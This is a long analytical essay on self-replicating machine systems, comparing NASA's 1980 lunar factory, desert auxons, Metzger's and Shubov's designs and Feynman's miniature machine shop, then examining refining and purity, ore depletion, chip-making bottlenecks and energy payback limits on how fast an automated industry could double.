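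These figures imply that the ordinary factory makes about 167 tonnes of cells a year. If it instead doubled in mass every year, it would weigh about 800,000 tonnes after 13 years and could then make all the cells within a year. One ordinary factory would need 6,000 years to make them, but 300 could do it in 20. Replication would avoid launching the other 299, each as heavy as the cargo of about four Apollo missions.

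Robert Frosch, then head of NASA, said in a speech that September that the technology already existed and that development would take about a decade. The agency gave the subject to its 1980 summer study at the University of Santa Clara, which lasted ten weeks and cost under $1 million. The study's leaders at first avoided full self-replication because they considered it too controversial. Frosch came in the third week and insisted on it, and four participants broke away to form a new team. This account comes from Freitas, who was one of the four and therefore has a stake in it.

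### The 100-tonne seed

The team's seed factory unfolds into a disc 120 metres across. Robots melt the lunar soil into a floor of basalt slabs, dig a ring-shaped pit around it and carry the soil to a chemical plant. Other machines turn the plant's output into parts and assemble them at the rim, so the disc grows outward under a roof of solar cells. Freitas and Gilbreath give these estimates for a seed that makes 100 tonnes of its own components in a working year:

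| Subsystem | Mass (tonnes) | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons that guide the robots | 1 | Not given |
| Five paving robots | 12 | Up to 10 kW |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | Up to 10 kW |
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 | 380 kW–11 MW |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20.4 | 0.3–345 kW |
| Assembly, warehouse, transport and repair | 6.1–7.2 | 56–76 kW |
| Central computer | 2.2 | 37 kW |
| Solar roof | 22 | Supplies the rest |
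| Total | 63–146 | 0.47–11.5 MW |
| Nominal design | 100 | 1.7 MW |

The team assumed a replication time of one year rather than calculating it. The year was a "strawman", a provisional figure to design around, and the team then estimated what equipment could make 100 tonnes in that time. Freitas and Zachary (1981) call the year a trial value. The team chose the mass in much the same way, because NASA could plausibly land 100 tonnes, Frosch had already used the figure in public, and some of the equipment could not be made much smaller.

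As a rough check, equipment estimated to weigh between 63 and 146 tonnes and make 100 tonnes a working year would need between 0.63 and 1.46 working years to make its own mass. But each working year takes two calendar years in the team's growth table, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops for the two-week lunar night. The nominal factory therefore doubles every two calendar years, with a range of 15 months to nearly three years. The slower growth schedule reaches 512 factories after nine working years of copying, or 18 calendar years, and a million tonnes of solar cells would take more than 25 calendar years.

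A shortage of power could slow replication further. If the solar cells are 15 per cent efficient, a roof of them over the whole disc supplies at most about 2.3 megawatts. That covers the nominal requirement of 1.7 megawatts but is only a fifth of the highest estimate, 11.5 megawatts. A factory that needed that much would take about five times as long to copy itself, unless mirrors outside the disc supplied the rest as heat.

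### How much of itself could it make?

The team got furthest with materials. For each chemical element, it worked out how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory must process to make a kilogram of new factory:

R = O/(E × I)

To obtain a given element, the factory needs R = O/(I × E) kilograms of soil per kilogram of its own mass, where O is the element's share of the factory's mass, I is its share of the soil, and E is the share that the chemical plant recovers, which the team set at 93 per cent. Iron makes up 13.2 per cent of the soil on the lunar plains, so a factory that was half iron would need about 4 kg of soil per kilogram. A factory with 1 per cent copper would need about 750 kg, because the soil contains only 14.4 parts per million of copper. The same soil can yield every element in turn, so the element with the highest R determines the total amount of soil needed.

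A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would have to process 2,984 kg of soil for each kilogram of its own mass. The team's design needs only 18 elements and 45 kg of soil per kilogram, or 4,500 tonnes per copy. For example, it uses aluminium wire wrapped in spun basalt instead of the insulated copper wire a factory on Earth would use.

With either mix, 2 to 14 kg of soil would supply more than 90 per cent of the factory's mass, and nearly all the extra digging would be for the last few per cent. Freitas and Zachary concluded that it might be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10 per cent from Earth, including items such as microchips and ball bearings, though this can be true only for the first few copies.

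The calculation counts only atoms. To show that the factory could also make its parts, the team would have needed a complete parts list, and compiling one would take tens of thousands of working hours even for a simple system. The whole summer study, including the teams that worked on other subjects, took about 10,000 hours.

*LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the NASA report, bases its estimates on a typical part. If the average part weighs 0.1 kg, the seed contains a million parts, perhaps of a thousand kinds. Four processes would make them: casting in plaster moulds, depositing metal vapour to form sheets, extruding basalt fibre, and laser cutting. One robot would have to prepare a mould every 30 seconds for a working year.

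The appendix checks these four processes against a list of common machine parts, but they don't cover all of it. The list includes gaskets, seals and hoses, and none of the processes makes rubber. The laser needs accurate mirrors, which the appendix suggests another laser could shape. The appendix says that parts closure had no satisfactory solution yet. It allows 7 tonnes and 20 kilowatts for a chip-making plant, based on a personal communication. The lowest fabrication mass in the table is about 0.1 tonnes, so it can't include that plant.

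The information requirement looked easier to meet. A full description of the seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a phone. Software that can run a factory unattended for years is much harder to obtain than storage. The team allowed for people on Earth to operate the machines remotely. The factory could then copy its hardware but would still depend on human labour.

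### Why NASA did not fund it

Frosch left when the presidency changed hands in 1981. According to Freitas and Merkle, the incoming leadership chose not to fund the plan, probably because of resistance within the agency. Georg von Tiesenhausen, another of the four team members, applied for a follow-up study, but nothing came of it. Frosch later recalled that "too many other problems got in the way". The engineer George Friedman discussed the subject with robotics managers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and elsewhere, who told him that self-replication was too difficult, would take too long to research and wasn't necessary for scientific missions.

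Most of these reasons concern priorities, so the lack of funding is weak evidence that the design would have failed. It also means that nobody tested the team's forecasts, including the one in the appendix that the necessary automation would be ready within 10 to 20 years, but only if it was funded.

### Desert robots

In 1992 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt were looking for an affordable way to get enough machinery to turn carbon dioxide from the air into rock, and they decided that the machines would have to build themselves. Their 1995 design is a desert colony of small robots called auxons. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, robots 10 to 30 cm long run on electrified ceramic tracks among solar panels and kilns. Some dig or carry dirt, and others make or assemble parts. The colony would double every three to six months.

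Dirt contains plenty of iron and aluminium, but both are bound to oxygen. Bass explains in *Robot, Build Thyself* how the colony would remove it. Hot silicon takes the oxygen from iron, sodium, potassium and magnesium, and becomes silicon dioxide. Carbon converts this back into silicon and gives off carbon monoxide. Hydrogen turns the carbon monoxide into carbon and water, and electricity splits the water to recover the hydrogen. Carbon also frees the aluminium. All the chemicals in the cycle are made from the ten most common elements in the dirt, so the colony can replace any that it loses. NASA's chemical plant, by contrast, used an acid containing fluorine, which is scarce on the Moon.

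The process needs temperatures of up to 2,300°C. Reynolds Metals once built a pilot plant that made aluminium with carbon. It worked but cost too much. Freitas and Merkle warn that hydrogen leaks easily from equipment at 1,800°C and could explode in air. They also note that Lackner and Wendt never list the elements in the robots, the furnace sensors or the chip plant, so the design shows closure only for the process chemicals. Lackner and Wendt were trying to show that the idea was not impossible, and did not draw up blueprints.

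Bass writes that a colony the size of a football field, doubling every six months, could cover the continent in ten years, but twenty doublings in that time would bring it to only about 5,600 km². Covering North America would take 16 years, or eight if the colony doubled every three months.

Distance would probably slow the colony's growth before then. Once a round colony covers a million square kilometres, doubling again within six months means moving its edge outward by 1.3 km a day. Output from kilns in the interior would have to travel hundreds of kilometres along tracks built for robots no bigger than a shoebox. The colony could send electricity to the edge instead, but the machines there would then have to do nearly all the work.

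### Starting with less than a full factory

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, propose launching an incomplete seed to the Moon. This first set of equipment weighs 7.7 tonnes, uses 64 kilowatts and can't copy itself. It makes a cruder second generation from poor alloys, and this second set weighs two and a half times as much for the same work. Later generations use better materials and make more of their own electronics: 90 per cent in the third, 95 in the fourth, 99 in the fifth and all of it in the sixth. People on Earth steer the robots at first, but by the sixth generation they work almost by themselves.

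The growth rate depends mainly on 3D printers. Each set has eight, and Metzger and colleagues assumed that each printer makes 0.5 kg of parts an hour, although commercial printers then made only 0.10 to 0.15 kg. If the printers run 70 per cent of the time, they make about 24.5 tonnes a year, so a second-generation set of 19 tonnes takes a little over nine months. At 0.1 kg an hour it would take nearly four years, and Metzger and colleagues say a generation might have to work for as long as ten years.

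Adding printers speeds up replication only up to a point, because the system has to print those too. A 169-kilogram printer that produces 0.1 kg an hour and runs 70 per cent of the time needs about 100 days to print its own mass, however many printers the system has. Ribosomes limit the growth of bacteria in the same way. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting the parts in them, which they think could reach 1 kg an hour.

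Differences in speed compound over the generations. At full speed, their model turns 41 tonnes of launched equipment into 40,000 tonnes of industry, but at half speed it turns 12 tonnes into only 156. If the factory has sunlight for 40 per cent of the time instead of 70, each generation produces 1.75 times less, and after five generations output is a sixteenth of what it would have been.

In the half-speed case, the equipment stays near 100 tonnes for several generations, which Metzger and colleagues interpret as agreeing with NASA's seed mass. This is weak support for NASA's figure, because the plateau appears only when they deliberately slow the printers.

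Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, proposes having astronauts or remote operators run the factory instead of fully automating it. Earth would supply the most complicated machinery. Shubov gives neither a seed mass nor a doubling time, but the growth figures imply that the factory would start at very roughly 1,000 to 4,000 tonnes and 5 to 50 megawatts. The number of people also has to nearly double each time the factory doubles, so growth on Mars or Mercury would soon depend on how fast Earth could train and launch astronauts.

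Shubov measures how long ordinary machines take to produce their own mass. A 25-tonne machine that makes thin steel pipe needs two days, and machines that make nuts need 10 to 26 days. A part passes through about five machines, so Shubov estimates 12 to 20 days for all the shaping. The metal printers in the same study are much slower. If they print steel without stopping, a 97 kg printer takes about a month to produce its own mass, and a 600 kg printer takes between 21 months and nearly nine years.

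Specialised machines are fast, but a small seed factory would need a great many of them, and most would stand idle most of the time. A printer or casting robot can make many kinds of part, but slowly. A larger factory can keep specialised machines busy, so the smallest seed may not always grow fastest.

The engineer Alex Ellery has worked on closure since 2016 by reducing the number of materials a factory needs, favoring common rock-forming minerals and materials that can do several jobs. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes a lunar industry of this kind that recycles all its chemical reagents but still needs some material from asteroids to reach full closure. Nuclear fission would power the industry, letting it work through the lunar night and avoid the doubling of replication time in NASA's design. The NASA team had decided against a reactor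 in a second, much larger design because the reactor would be heavy and hard to copy.

### Are smaller factories faster?

Carl Feynman's *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* proposes a 50-kilogram machine shop in a metal box a metre across. A two-armed robot 30 cm tall would operate a miniature mill, lathe, grinder and other tools under the control of an AI model in a data centre. The shop would start from a 60-kilogram package of steel, electronics and other supplies, so it would not mine or chemically process raw materials as NASA's design would.

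Feynman expects it to copy itself in five weeks, and the estimate has four steps:

1. A machinist would need about a year to build the contents of a full-size machine shop. Feynman worked this out from the price of machine tools, by treating everything above the cost of the steel as labour, and a professional machinist agreed.
2. A robot can work day and night, which cuts the year to three months.
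3. The robot is clumsier than a person, which doubles the time to six months.
4. The shop is a fifth of normal size, which cuts six months to five weeks.

The last step, shrinking every length fivefold, makes the most difference. It reduces a shop of 6,250 kg to 50 kg. If the tools still move at the same speed, a cut that was 50 cm long is now 10 cm long and takes a fifth of the time. The depth and width of each cut shrink in proportion to the part, so the number of cuts stays the same. The cutting force and the cross-section of the metal that resists it both fall 25-fold, so the machine bends no more in proportion to its size. Replication time is then proportional to length, or to the cube root of mass.

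This reasoning is sound for cutting metal, but Feynman admits that motors and ovens don't shrink as well. Tolerances also get tighter, so a part that must be accurate to 0.01 mm at full size must be accurate to 0.002 mm in miniature. The robot still has just as many parts to pick up, inspect and clamp, and the computation for each one takes as long as before. If a quarter of the work doesn't get faster, the copy takes ten weeks.

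Small shops also use more electronics for their mass. Together, 125 of them weigh as much as one full-size shop and produce five times as much, but they need 125 robots, each with its own cameras and controllers. Each copy also needs about a kilogram of non-steel supplies. Feynman imagines a billion machine shops on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic after three years, which would need about a million tonnes of these supplies.

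The weakest assumption may be that the robot can work without human help. In the comments on *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, one reader objected that no AI in use could make a robot arm do a machinist's routine jobs, such as changing worn cutting tips and clearing tangles of metal shavings. A robot that stopped for human help several times a day would lose much of the time it gained by working at night.

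Steelmaking is also hard to scale down because small furnaces lose heat too quickly. Feynman guesses that the smallest practical furnace holds a cubic metre of molten steel, enough for about 100 machine shops. Similarly, the acid plant designed by NASA's team could not be much smaller than a tonne. The system must copy these larger machines too. If machine shops made up a fifth of a complete system by mass, they would take five weeks to produce their own mass but 25 weeks to produce the mass of the whole system.

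Freitas and Merkle plotted replication time against mass. The auxons, NASA's lunar factory and a self-copying space probe that Freitas designed in 1980 all lie near a line on which time rises with the fourth root of mass, roughly as it does for organisms. The fit is loose, though. The probe is 4.4 times as heavy as the lunar factory, so by this rule it should take about one and a half times as long to copy itself, but Freitas's design takes 54 years.

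The points on the chart are also design figures, and one of them is the one-year replication time that the NASA team chose in advance. Feynman's cube-root rule has the same problem. Extending it from 50 kg to 100 tonnes gives 63 weeks, which is close to NASA's figure only by coincidence.

### What the designs assume

| Design | Seed mass | Power | Doubling time | Closure | Assumed but not shown |
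|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA lunar factory, 1980 | 100 tonnes | 1.7 MW | 1 working year (2 calendar years), chosen in advance | All elements; parts only argued to be plausible | Automatic chip-making and years of unattended work |
| Lackner and Wendt, 1995 | Area of a football field | Own solar panels | 3–6 months | Process chemicals only | Leak-proof furnaces; robots and chips made from dirt |
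| Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 tonnes at first, 12–41 launched in all | 64 kW at first | About 9 months for the first step | Full by the sixth generation | Printers several times faster; rapid progress in robotics |
| Shubov | Roughly 1,000–4,000 tonnes (implied) | 5–50 MW (implied) | Not given | Nearly all parts; complex machines from Earth | A workforce that grows almost as fast as the factory |
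| Feynman's machine shop | 50 kg | 3 kW | 5 weeks | Makes parts from supplied steel; electronics imported | A robot with a machinist's skills |

The doubling times are not directly comparable, because Feynman's assumes a supply of finished steel and NASA's starts from lunar soil. They are also not independent findings, since NASA's is a target and Metzger's depends on a printing speed that Metzger and colleagues call a high estimate. Only Feynman's is based on how long people take to do the work, but it covers just one part of a factory.

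The budgets in these design studies are better for finding bottlenecks than for predicting how fast a factory would replicate. NASA's budget shows that chemical processing would use at least four-fifths of the power, and Metzger's shows that a faster printer would help more than a lighter excavator. Both results would hold even if the totals were far off. A predicted doubling time is less reliable because it assumes that every machine works as planned and that none waits long for parts or repairs. Better technology could make up for some of the lost time. The NASA team designed its factory before metal printers existed, and the factory's computer alone would have weighed 2.2 tonnes.

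None of the designs has led to a working factory. Shubov thinks designing the parts-shaping and assembly machinery alone might take hundreds of thousands of expert-years, whereas the NASA summer study took about five expert-years.

The NASA team proposed replacing its estimates with measurements in four phases. In the first phase, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from supplied modules, and the copy would have to make another. In the second, the robot would also make other products. In the third, it would receive only bars, sheets and ingots, and in the fourth, only ore. The Cornell cubes did roughly the first half of phase one, and RepRap printers have done a little of phase three, with people assembling the parts. Phase three would give the first measured copying time for a system that makes its own machine tools. Feynman's machine shop is small enough for a single laboratory to attempt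 this phase.

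## Feedstock, purity and the parts hardest to make

Feynman's machine shop would start from finished steel, which would avoid the refining that takes most of the power in NASA's design. Assembly joins parts that already have the right shape and composition, and a robot can replace a wrong part. Refining starts with rock, in which the useful atoms are mixed with many others or strongly bonded to oxygen or sulphur. Robots can't sort these atoms one at a time, so a refinery has to use heat, acids and electric current. A self-replicating system must therefore also make the furnaces, acids and tanks.

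### From ore to copper wire

Copper ore now averages about 0.5 per cent copper, so a tonne of metal takes about 200 tonnes of ore, not counting the barren rock that miners remove to reach it. A mill grinds the ore to powder and stirs it with water, chemicals and air. The copper minerals stick to the air bubbles and float off as about 3.3 tonnes of concentrate, which is 30 per cent copper, leaving about 197 tonnes of waste sand.

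A smelter then burns off the sulphur and melts the iron into slag, leaving copper that is about 99.5 per cent pure. The most common copper mineral contains as much sulphur as copper by weight, so each tonne of copper also yields about three tonnes of sulphuric acid if the plant captures the gas.

Electrorefining removes most of the remaining impurities. The refinery hangs slabs of this copper in an acid bath and passes a current through them. The slabs dissolve, and 99.99 per cent pure copper builds up on plates opposite. Gold and silver sink to the bottom as sludge, while nickel and arsenic stay in the liquid. The process takes about a week, because a current strong enough to speed it up would make the copper grow in spikes. A steel billet, by comparison, cools enough to handle in about 18 hours.

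Copper for wire must be purified because even small amounts of some impurities can make it unsuitable. A few hundredths of a per cent of phosphorus can cut its conductivity by a fifth, and a motor winding then gives off a quarter more heat at the same current. A few thousandths of a per cent of bismuth can make the metal too brittle to draw into wire. Thicker wire can make up for poor conductivity, but it makes the motor heavier.

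By the formula for construction lag, the week of waiting raises the effective cost of the copper by only 1.3 per cent for a system that doubles every year. It would double the cost for a system that doubled every week.

### From quartz to a silicon chip

Quartz is nearly half silicon by weight, so there is little waste rock, and the difficulty is purifying the silicon. A furnace at about 2,000°C uses coal, coke and wood chips to remove the oxygen from two to three tonnes of quartz, producing a tonne of metallurgical silicon. This is 98 to 99 per cent silicon, pure enough for aluminium alloys.

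To purify the silicon further, a chemical plant reacts ground silicon with hydrogen chloride at around 300°C to form trichlorosilane, which boils at 32°C. Boron chloride boils at about 13°C and phosphorus chloride at 76°C, so tall distillation columns can separate them from the trichlorosilane. The purified vapour then flows with hydrogen over silicon rods at about 1,100°C, and silicon builds up on the rods over several days. The product, polysilicon, is at least 99.9999999 per cent pure, or "nine nines".

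Polysilicon consists of many small crystals, but a chip must be made from a single crystal. The manufacturer melts the polysilicon in a quartz crucible and draws a crystal upwards at about a millimetre a minute. A 1.5-metre crystal therefore takes about a day, plus time for melting and cooling. Saws cut it into wafers less than a millimetre thick. Printing circuits on a wafer takes thousands of steps and can take months, according to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*.

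In metallurgical silicon, one or two atoms in every hundred are foreign. Nine-nines silicon (99.9999999% pure) has one in a billion, at least ten million times fewer. Chipmakers need this purity because they control how silicon conducts by adding boron or phosphorus, sometimes as little as one atom in 50 million, and stray atoms would swamp such a small dose. Iron and copper impurities also trap electric charge, which weakens solar cells and makes transistors leak current. Making the chip thicker doesn't compensate for impure silicon the way a thicker wire compensates for impure copper.

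### Purity needs its own equipment

Each extra purification step adds reagents, vessels and waste that the system has to make or handle. In one of the main reactions on the hot rods, four molecules of trichlorosilane deposit only one atom of silicon, and the other three silicon atoms end up in silicon tetrachloride. For each tonne of silicon, this reaction produces 18 tonnes of silicon tetrachloride, which gives off acid fumes in moist air.

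Modern plants use hydrogen to turn the by-product back into trichlorosilane. But a plant that recovers 99 per cent of it still loses 180 kg per tonne of silicon, most of it chlorine. A system with full closure would need salt, a plant to extract chlorine from it, and pipes that hydrogen chloride doesn't corrode. It would also need very pure quartz for the crucibles, which wear out quickly.

Ellery's approach of using few materials and recycling the reagents would reduce this burden. One example in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* is the carbonyl process, which uses carbon monoxide to separate nickel, iron and cobalt. Nickel reacts with carbon monoxide to form a gas at 55°C and atmospheric pressure, while iron needs 175°C and about 100 times that pressure. Heating the gas releases the metal, more than 99 per cent pure, and the carbon monoxide can be reused.

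Recycling also requires equipment. Ellery would recover hydrochloric acid from calcium chloride brine at 380–500°C and 230–580 times atmospheric pressure, so the system would have to build vessels that can hold hot acid at that pressure. Metal that is 99 per cent pure is good enough for frames and magnets but doesn't help with chips. Ellery has elsewhere proposed computing with vacuum tubes, which don't need pure silicon. A modern processor has tens of billions of transistors, so tubes might run a simple controller but not a large AI model.

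Binder's figures for American industry give a rough measure of how much more equipment chips need than metals do. A smelter or refinery for metals such as copper has to run for about 72 days before the materials passing through it embody as much electricity as went into building it. For a semiconductor plant the figure is 235 days.

Chips weigh very little. The wafers that chipmakers use in a year weigh roughly 15,000 tonnes in total, while mines produce 23 million tonnes of copper a year. A young machine system could therefore import its chips by air and concentrate on metals.

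### When the good ore runs out

Copper ore mined in 1900 contained about 2 per cent copper, four times as much as today's. Halving the grade doubles the rock a mine must move and grind for each tonne of metal, and roughly doubles the equipment needed to do it. Smelting requirements stay the same, because the concentrate is the same whatever ore it came from. Between 2003 and 2013, grades at Chilean copper mines fell by 25 per cent and the mines' energy use rose by 46 per cent, somewhat more than this rule predicts if output stayed the same.

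*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the rule to estimate how much more mining equipment each tonne of metal would need in a larger economy:

| Metal | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Cobalt | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Rare earths (dysprosium) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
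| Platinum metals (iridium) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Over several doublings, this comes to two to three times the equipment for copper, nickel, lead and zinc, and about one and a half times for iron. The growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year, which lengthens the doubling time of ten and a half months by about eight days. The effect is small because mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, according to Binder. Even if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed 20 times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall only to 0.75 a year.

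The figures for a tenfold economy are the least reliable. They assume copper ore of about 0.15 per cent, but the usual flotation method stops being practical at around 0.2 per cent. Below about 0.1 per cent, copper no longer forms its own grains, and its atoms are spread through ordinary rock. A refinery would have to dissolve the whole rock to extract them, which would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times the energy.

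Ore may also run short. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper and still use nearly all of it. An economy that doubles every year would be ten times as large in little more than three years. If it used copper in the same way, it would need another 7.2 billion tonnes, but the estimated total in the ground, including undiscovered deposits, is 5 to 6 billion.

Aluminium is the obvious substitute for copper. It makes up about 8 per cent of the Earth's crust, and most overhead power lines already use it. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Aluminium motors are about 1.3 times as large as copper ones, a difference most factories could accept.

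Some rarer metals have a different problem. Cobalt comes almost entirely from copper and nickel mines, so its supply can't grow independently of theirs. Dysprosium, which helps magnets in motors withstand heat, occurs mixed with other rare earths. A system that needed a lot of it would have to mine and process 50 to 100 tonnes of material for each tonne of dysprosium. Iridium production is only seven or eight tonnes a year. The main large use that might run short of iridium is one type of hydrogen plant, but there is an alternative that needs none.

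These estimates treat depletion as an increase in the equipment needed per tonne and mostly leave out the time needed to open a mine. Doubling the world's stock of copper in one year would take 35 times the present annual output, so mining capacity would have to double about five times first. New mines today usually take more than a decade to go from discovery to production, although exploration, financing and permits account for much of that. A fast-growing system would have to find and prepare deposits several doublings before it needed them.

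### Elements that a solar build-out would exhaust

Binder's solar power system, which uses very thin panels to save energy, would face different shortages because it needs small amounts of several scarce elements. Dividing the known reserves of each element by the amount needed per terawatt gives the system size at which that element would run short. For comparison, the world uses about 18 terawatts of power.

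| Element | Reserves (million tonnes) | Power at which reserves run out | Doublings from present world power | Possible way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | At most 0.19 | 60 terawatts | 1.8 | Panels without caesium |
| Iodine | 6.3 | 70 terawatts | 1.9 | Extraction from seawater |
| Tin | 6.0 | 480 terawatts | 4.7 | None proposed |
| Nickel | 140 | 540 terawatts | 4.9 | Poorer ores; sea-floor nodules |
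| Copper | 980 | 1,100 terawatts | 5.9 | Poorer ores; aluminium |

Reserves are only the deposits that companies have measured and can mine profitably now, so the limits are probably higher. For example, the sea floor in one part of the Pacific holds about 270 million tonnes of nickel, though nobody had mined it commercially by 2025. Caesium is the most urgent case because its reserves are small, but it is one of the easier elements to remove from the design, since only the light-absorbing layer contains it.

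Binder's panels are meant to last one year, so recycling also matters. In a system that doubles yearly, the worn-out panels from all earlier years add up to about as much as the working ones. Throwing away the worn-out panels would bring each shortage forward by one doubling. Without recycling, the system would need a complete new supply of every element each year once growth stopped.

A reader of Binder's work pointed out that the mineral estimates leave out silver and gold, which is important in electronics. The reader calculated that extracting today's output of the two metals from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. That scale is plausible for gold. Ordinary rock contains about 4 grams of gold per thousand tonnes, so matching the present output of roughly 3,500 tonnes a year would mean processing almost 900 billion tonnes of rock. At $100 a tonne, that would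 cost nearly $90 trillion, a large part of world economic output.

A machine system wouldn't need that much gold. Electronics take less than a tenth of the supply, and most of the rest goes into jewellery and investment. People hold over 200,000 tonnes, enough for several hundred years of electronics at today's rate, or for about nine doublings of the total amount used. Silver is harder to dismiss as a constraint, because industry uses more than half of it. However, Binder's panels contain no silver and conduct current through carbon and copper.

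### Could chips hold everything back?

Factories might limit chipmaking, but raw material will not. In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer at a Samsung chip plant considers AI that can do all office work at ten times human speed, with capable robots to help. The engineer expects this to raise annual growth in capacity for the most advanced chips from 14 per cent to only 17 to 18 per cent, which would shorten the doubling time from 5.3 years to a little over four.

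The argument rests on how long it takes to start producing chips. Building a chip plant takes 18 to 38 months depending on the country, and better planning might save three to six. A 180-tonne lithography machine, which prints the circuits, takes four or five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation. The most advanced plants have then needed one or two years to reach a good yield (the share of chips that work), because engineers have to run wafers through the whole process, study the defects, adjust the settings and try again. More robots would help little, because machines already do nearly everything in a modern plant except repairs.

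These delays are known from experience and are good evidence about the next two or three years, the period the engineer has in mind. The growth forecast is much weaker evidence, and the engineer calls it a guess. The yield delay applies mainly to new kinds of chip. A system that kept copying one proven plant could reuse its settings, though it would still have to test each copy.

Writing as djbinder in reply to a reader, Binder argued that chips are a small share of physical capital and that industry can make up for long lead times by building more capacity. The formula for construction lag shows when this works. Suppose chip plants would make up 1 per cent of all capital if they could start work immediately. A three-year build ties up resources for a year and a half on average, because builders spend gradually, and another year of work to raise yields brings the average wait to two and a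 half years. In an economy that doubles yearly, chipmaking would then need capital equal to about 6 per cent of the total, which is manageable. If the economy doubled every six months, the figure would be 32 per cent, and growth would have to slow.

A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives each industry its own delay, with extra start-up time for chip plants, and gets a growth rate of 0.68 a year, or a doubling time of just over 12 months. The calculation allows no time for permits and assumes construction at the fastest demonstrated speed. It also leaves out order backlogs, on the grounds that a queue isn't part of the time needed to build something. Customers wait 12 to 18 months for a lithography machine that takes four or five months to assemble, so more than half the wait has some other cause. If that cause is the slow grinding of mirrors rather than a queue, leaving it out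 makes the estimated growth rate too high.

The model also describes an economy that has already rearranged itself to grow quickly, whereas the Samsung engineer starts from today's factories, so both could be right. The reader who questioned Binder thought that extra spending might not be enough to expand such a complex industry quickly, and that chips might become the limit at the fourth doubling, if not the first. Binder remained sceptical but had not studied the question in detail, and accepted that the model of the transition might obscure chips by grouping them into a larger industry.

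Higher costs for robots and chips could slow growth more than Binder suggested. Binder wrote in August 2026 that even a tenfold increase in these costs would not affect growth significantly. But in the tables of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, making robot bodies ten times as expensive and increasing the computing needed per worker tenfold cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, raising the doubling time from ten and a half months to 18. Growth is still very fast by historical standards, but the slowdown is large.

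Motor controllers, power switches and most sensors use older kinds of chips, which plants can make without extreme-ultraviolet machines. The AI that directs the robots needs advanced chips, and those of the 7-nanometre class and finer made up only about a tenth of the world's wafer capacity in 2024. Binder's central estimate is that one server with eight processors can replace about 130 workers, but this relies on a figure for the human brain's computing power that could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. If that figure is 100 times too low, each server would replace only one or two workers, and chips would no longer be a small share of the capital.

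### Evidence that would settle it

The Samsung engineer would reconsider if ASML's output of extreme-ultraviolet machines rose from about 65 a year to more than 200 within two years. Output would have to double about every 15 months, close to the pace in Binder's model, so this is a fair test for both sides. The starting output may be lower, since TBPN Digest's *Chips or energy* (2026) puts it at roughly 50 machines a year, at $350 million each.

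Recent growth looks more like the engineer's forecast. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* reports that the chip market is growing by only 11 per cent in constant dollars, with low growth in chip equipment, even though AI has pushed prices up sharply. At that rate the market doubles in about six and a half years. But chipmakers have lost money by overbuilding in past booms, so some may be choosing to expand slowly.

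Comparing equipment orders with deliveries could show whether caution or physical limits are holding back supply. If orders tripled and deliveries barely rose for several years, the suppliers would be the bottleneck, and Binder's model would need longer delays. If deliveries rose soon after orders did, the shortage would have been mostly due to too little investment. It would also help to know how quickly an exact copy of a working plant reaches a good yield, and how much advanced computing a robot needs to do a factory job without human help.

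## Energy payback and waste heat

Every step from ore to finished robot takes energy, so a machine system that doubles has to double its power supply and get rid of twice as much waste heat.

### The payback bound

Suppose a fleet of solar panels delivers P watts, and adding one watt of capacity takes E joules, counting all the work from the mine onwards. A watt is a joule per second, so each new watt needs E seconds to repay its cost. This is the energy payback time, T. If the fleet spends its whole output on expansion, it adds P/T watts every second, so its growth rate cannot exceed

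r = 1/T

and it cannot double in less than 0.693T. At any slower rate, the fleet spends a share rT of its output on expansion and has the rest for other purposes. A system that needs half its power for something else can grow only half as fast as the bound allows. Ribosomes in a bacterium obey the same formula, with protein in place of energy.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder used American input-output tables to calculate payback times for an automated economy that runs entirely on electricity from present-day solar farms. Power generation has a payback time of about 1.6 years, so this economy cannot double in less than 1.1 years. Electricity is by far the tightest single limit, since the payback time is about a month for machine tools and 19 days for steel. Power stations that burn fuel also have a payback time of about a month, because the energy in fuel is already concentrated.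 But an economy that grew quickly on fossil fuels would release vast amounts of carbon dioxide long before it used them up.

Studies of individual solar systems give somewhat shorter times. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) puts the payback time at about one year, depending on location, which would allow a doubling in a little over eight months. Payback time varies greatly with sunshine. For the same rooftop panels, pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) reported payback times from 0.44 years in India to 1.42 years in Canada.

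These studies usually count each unit of solar electricity as the amount of fuel energy a power station would have used to produce it. If power stations turn 40 per cent of their fuel energy into electricity, one unit of solar electricity counts as 2.5 units of fuel energy. That is reasonable for a panel that replaces fuel, but a solar-powered machine economy has no fuel to save. If the panel factories used only electricity, the convention would scale the energy used to make a panel and the energy it produces equally, and the payback time would stay at one year. If the factories used only furnace heat, and each unit of heat had to be replaced by a unit of electricity, the payback time would rise to 2.5 years. Binder's figure of 1.6 years lies between the two.

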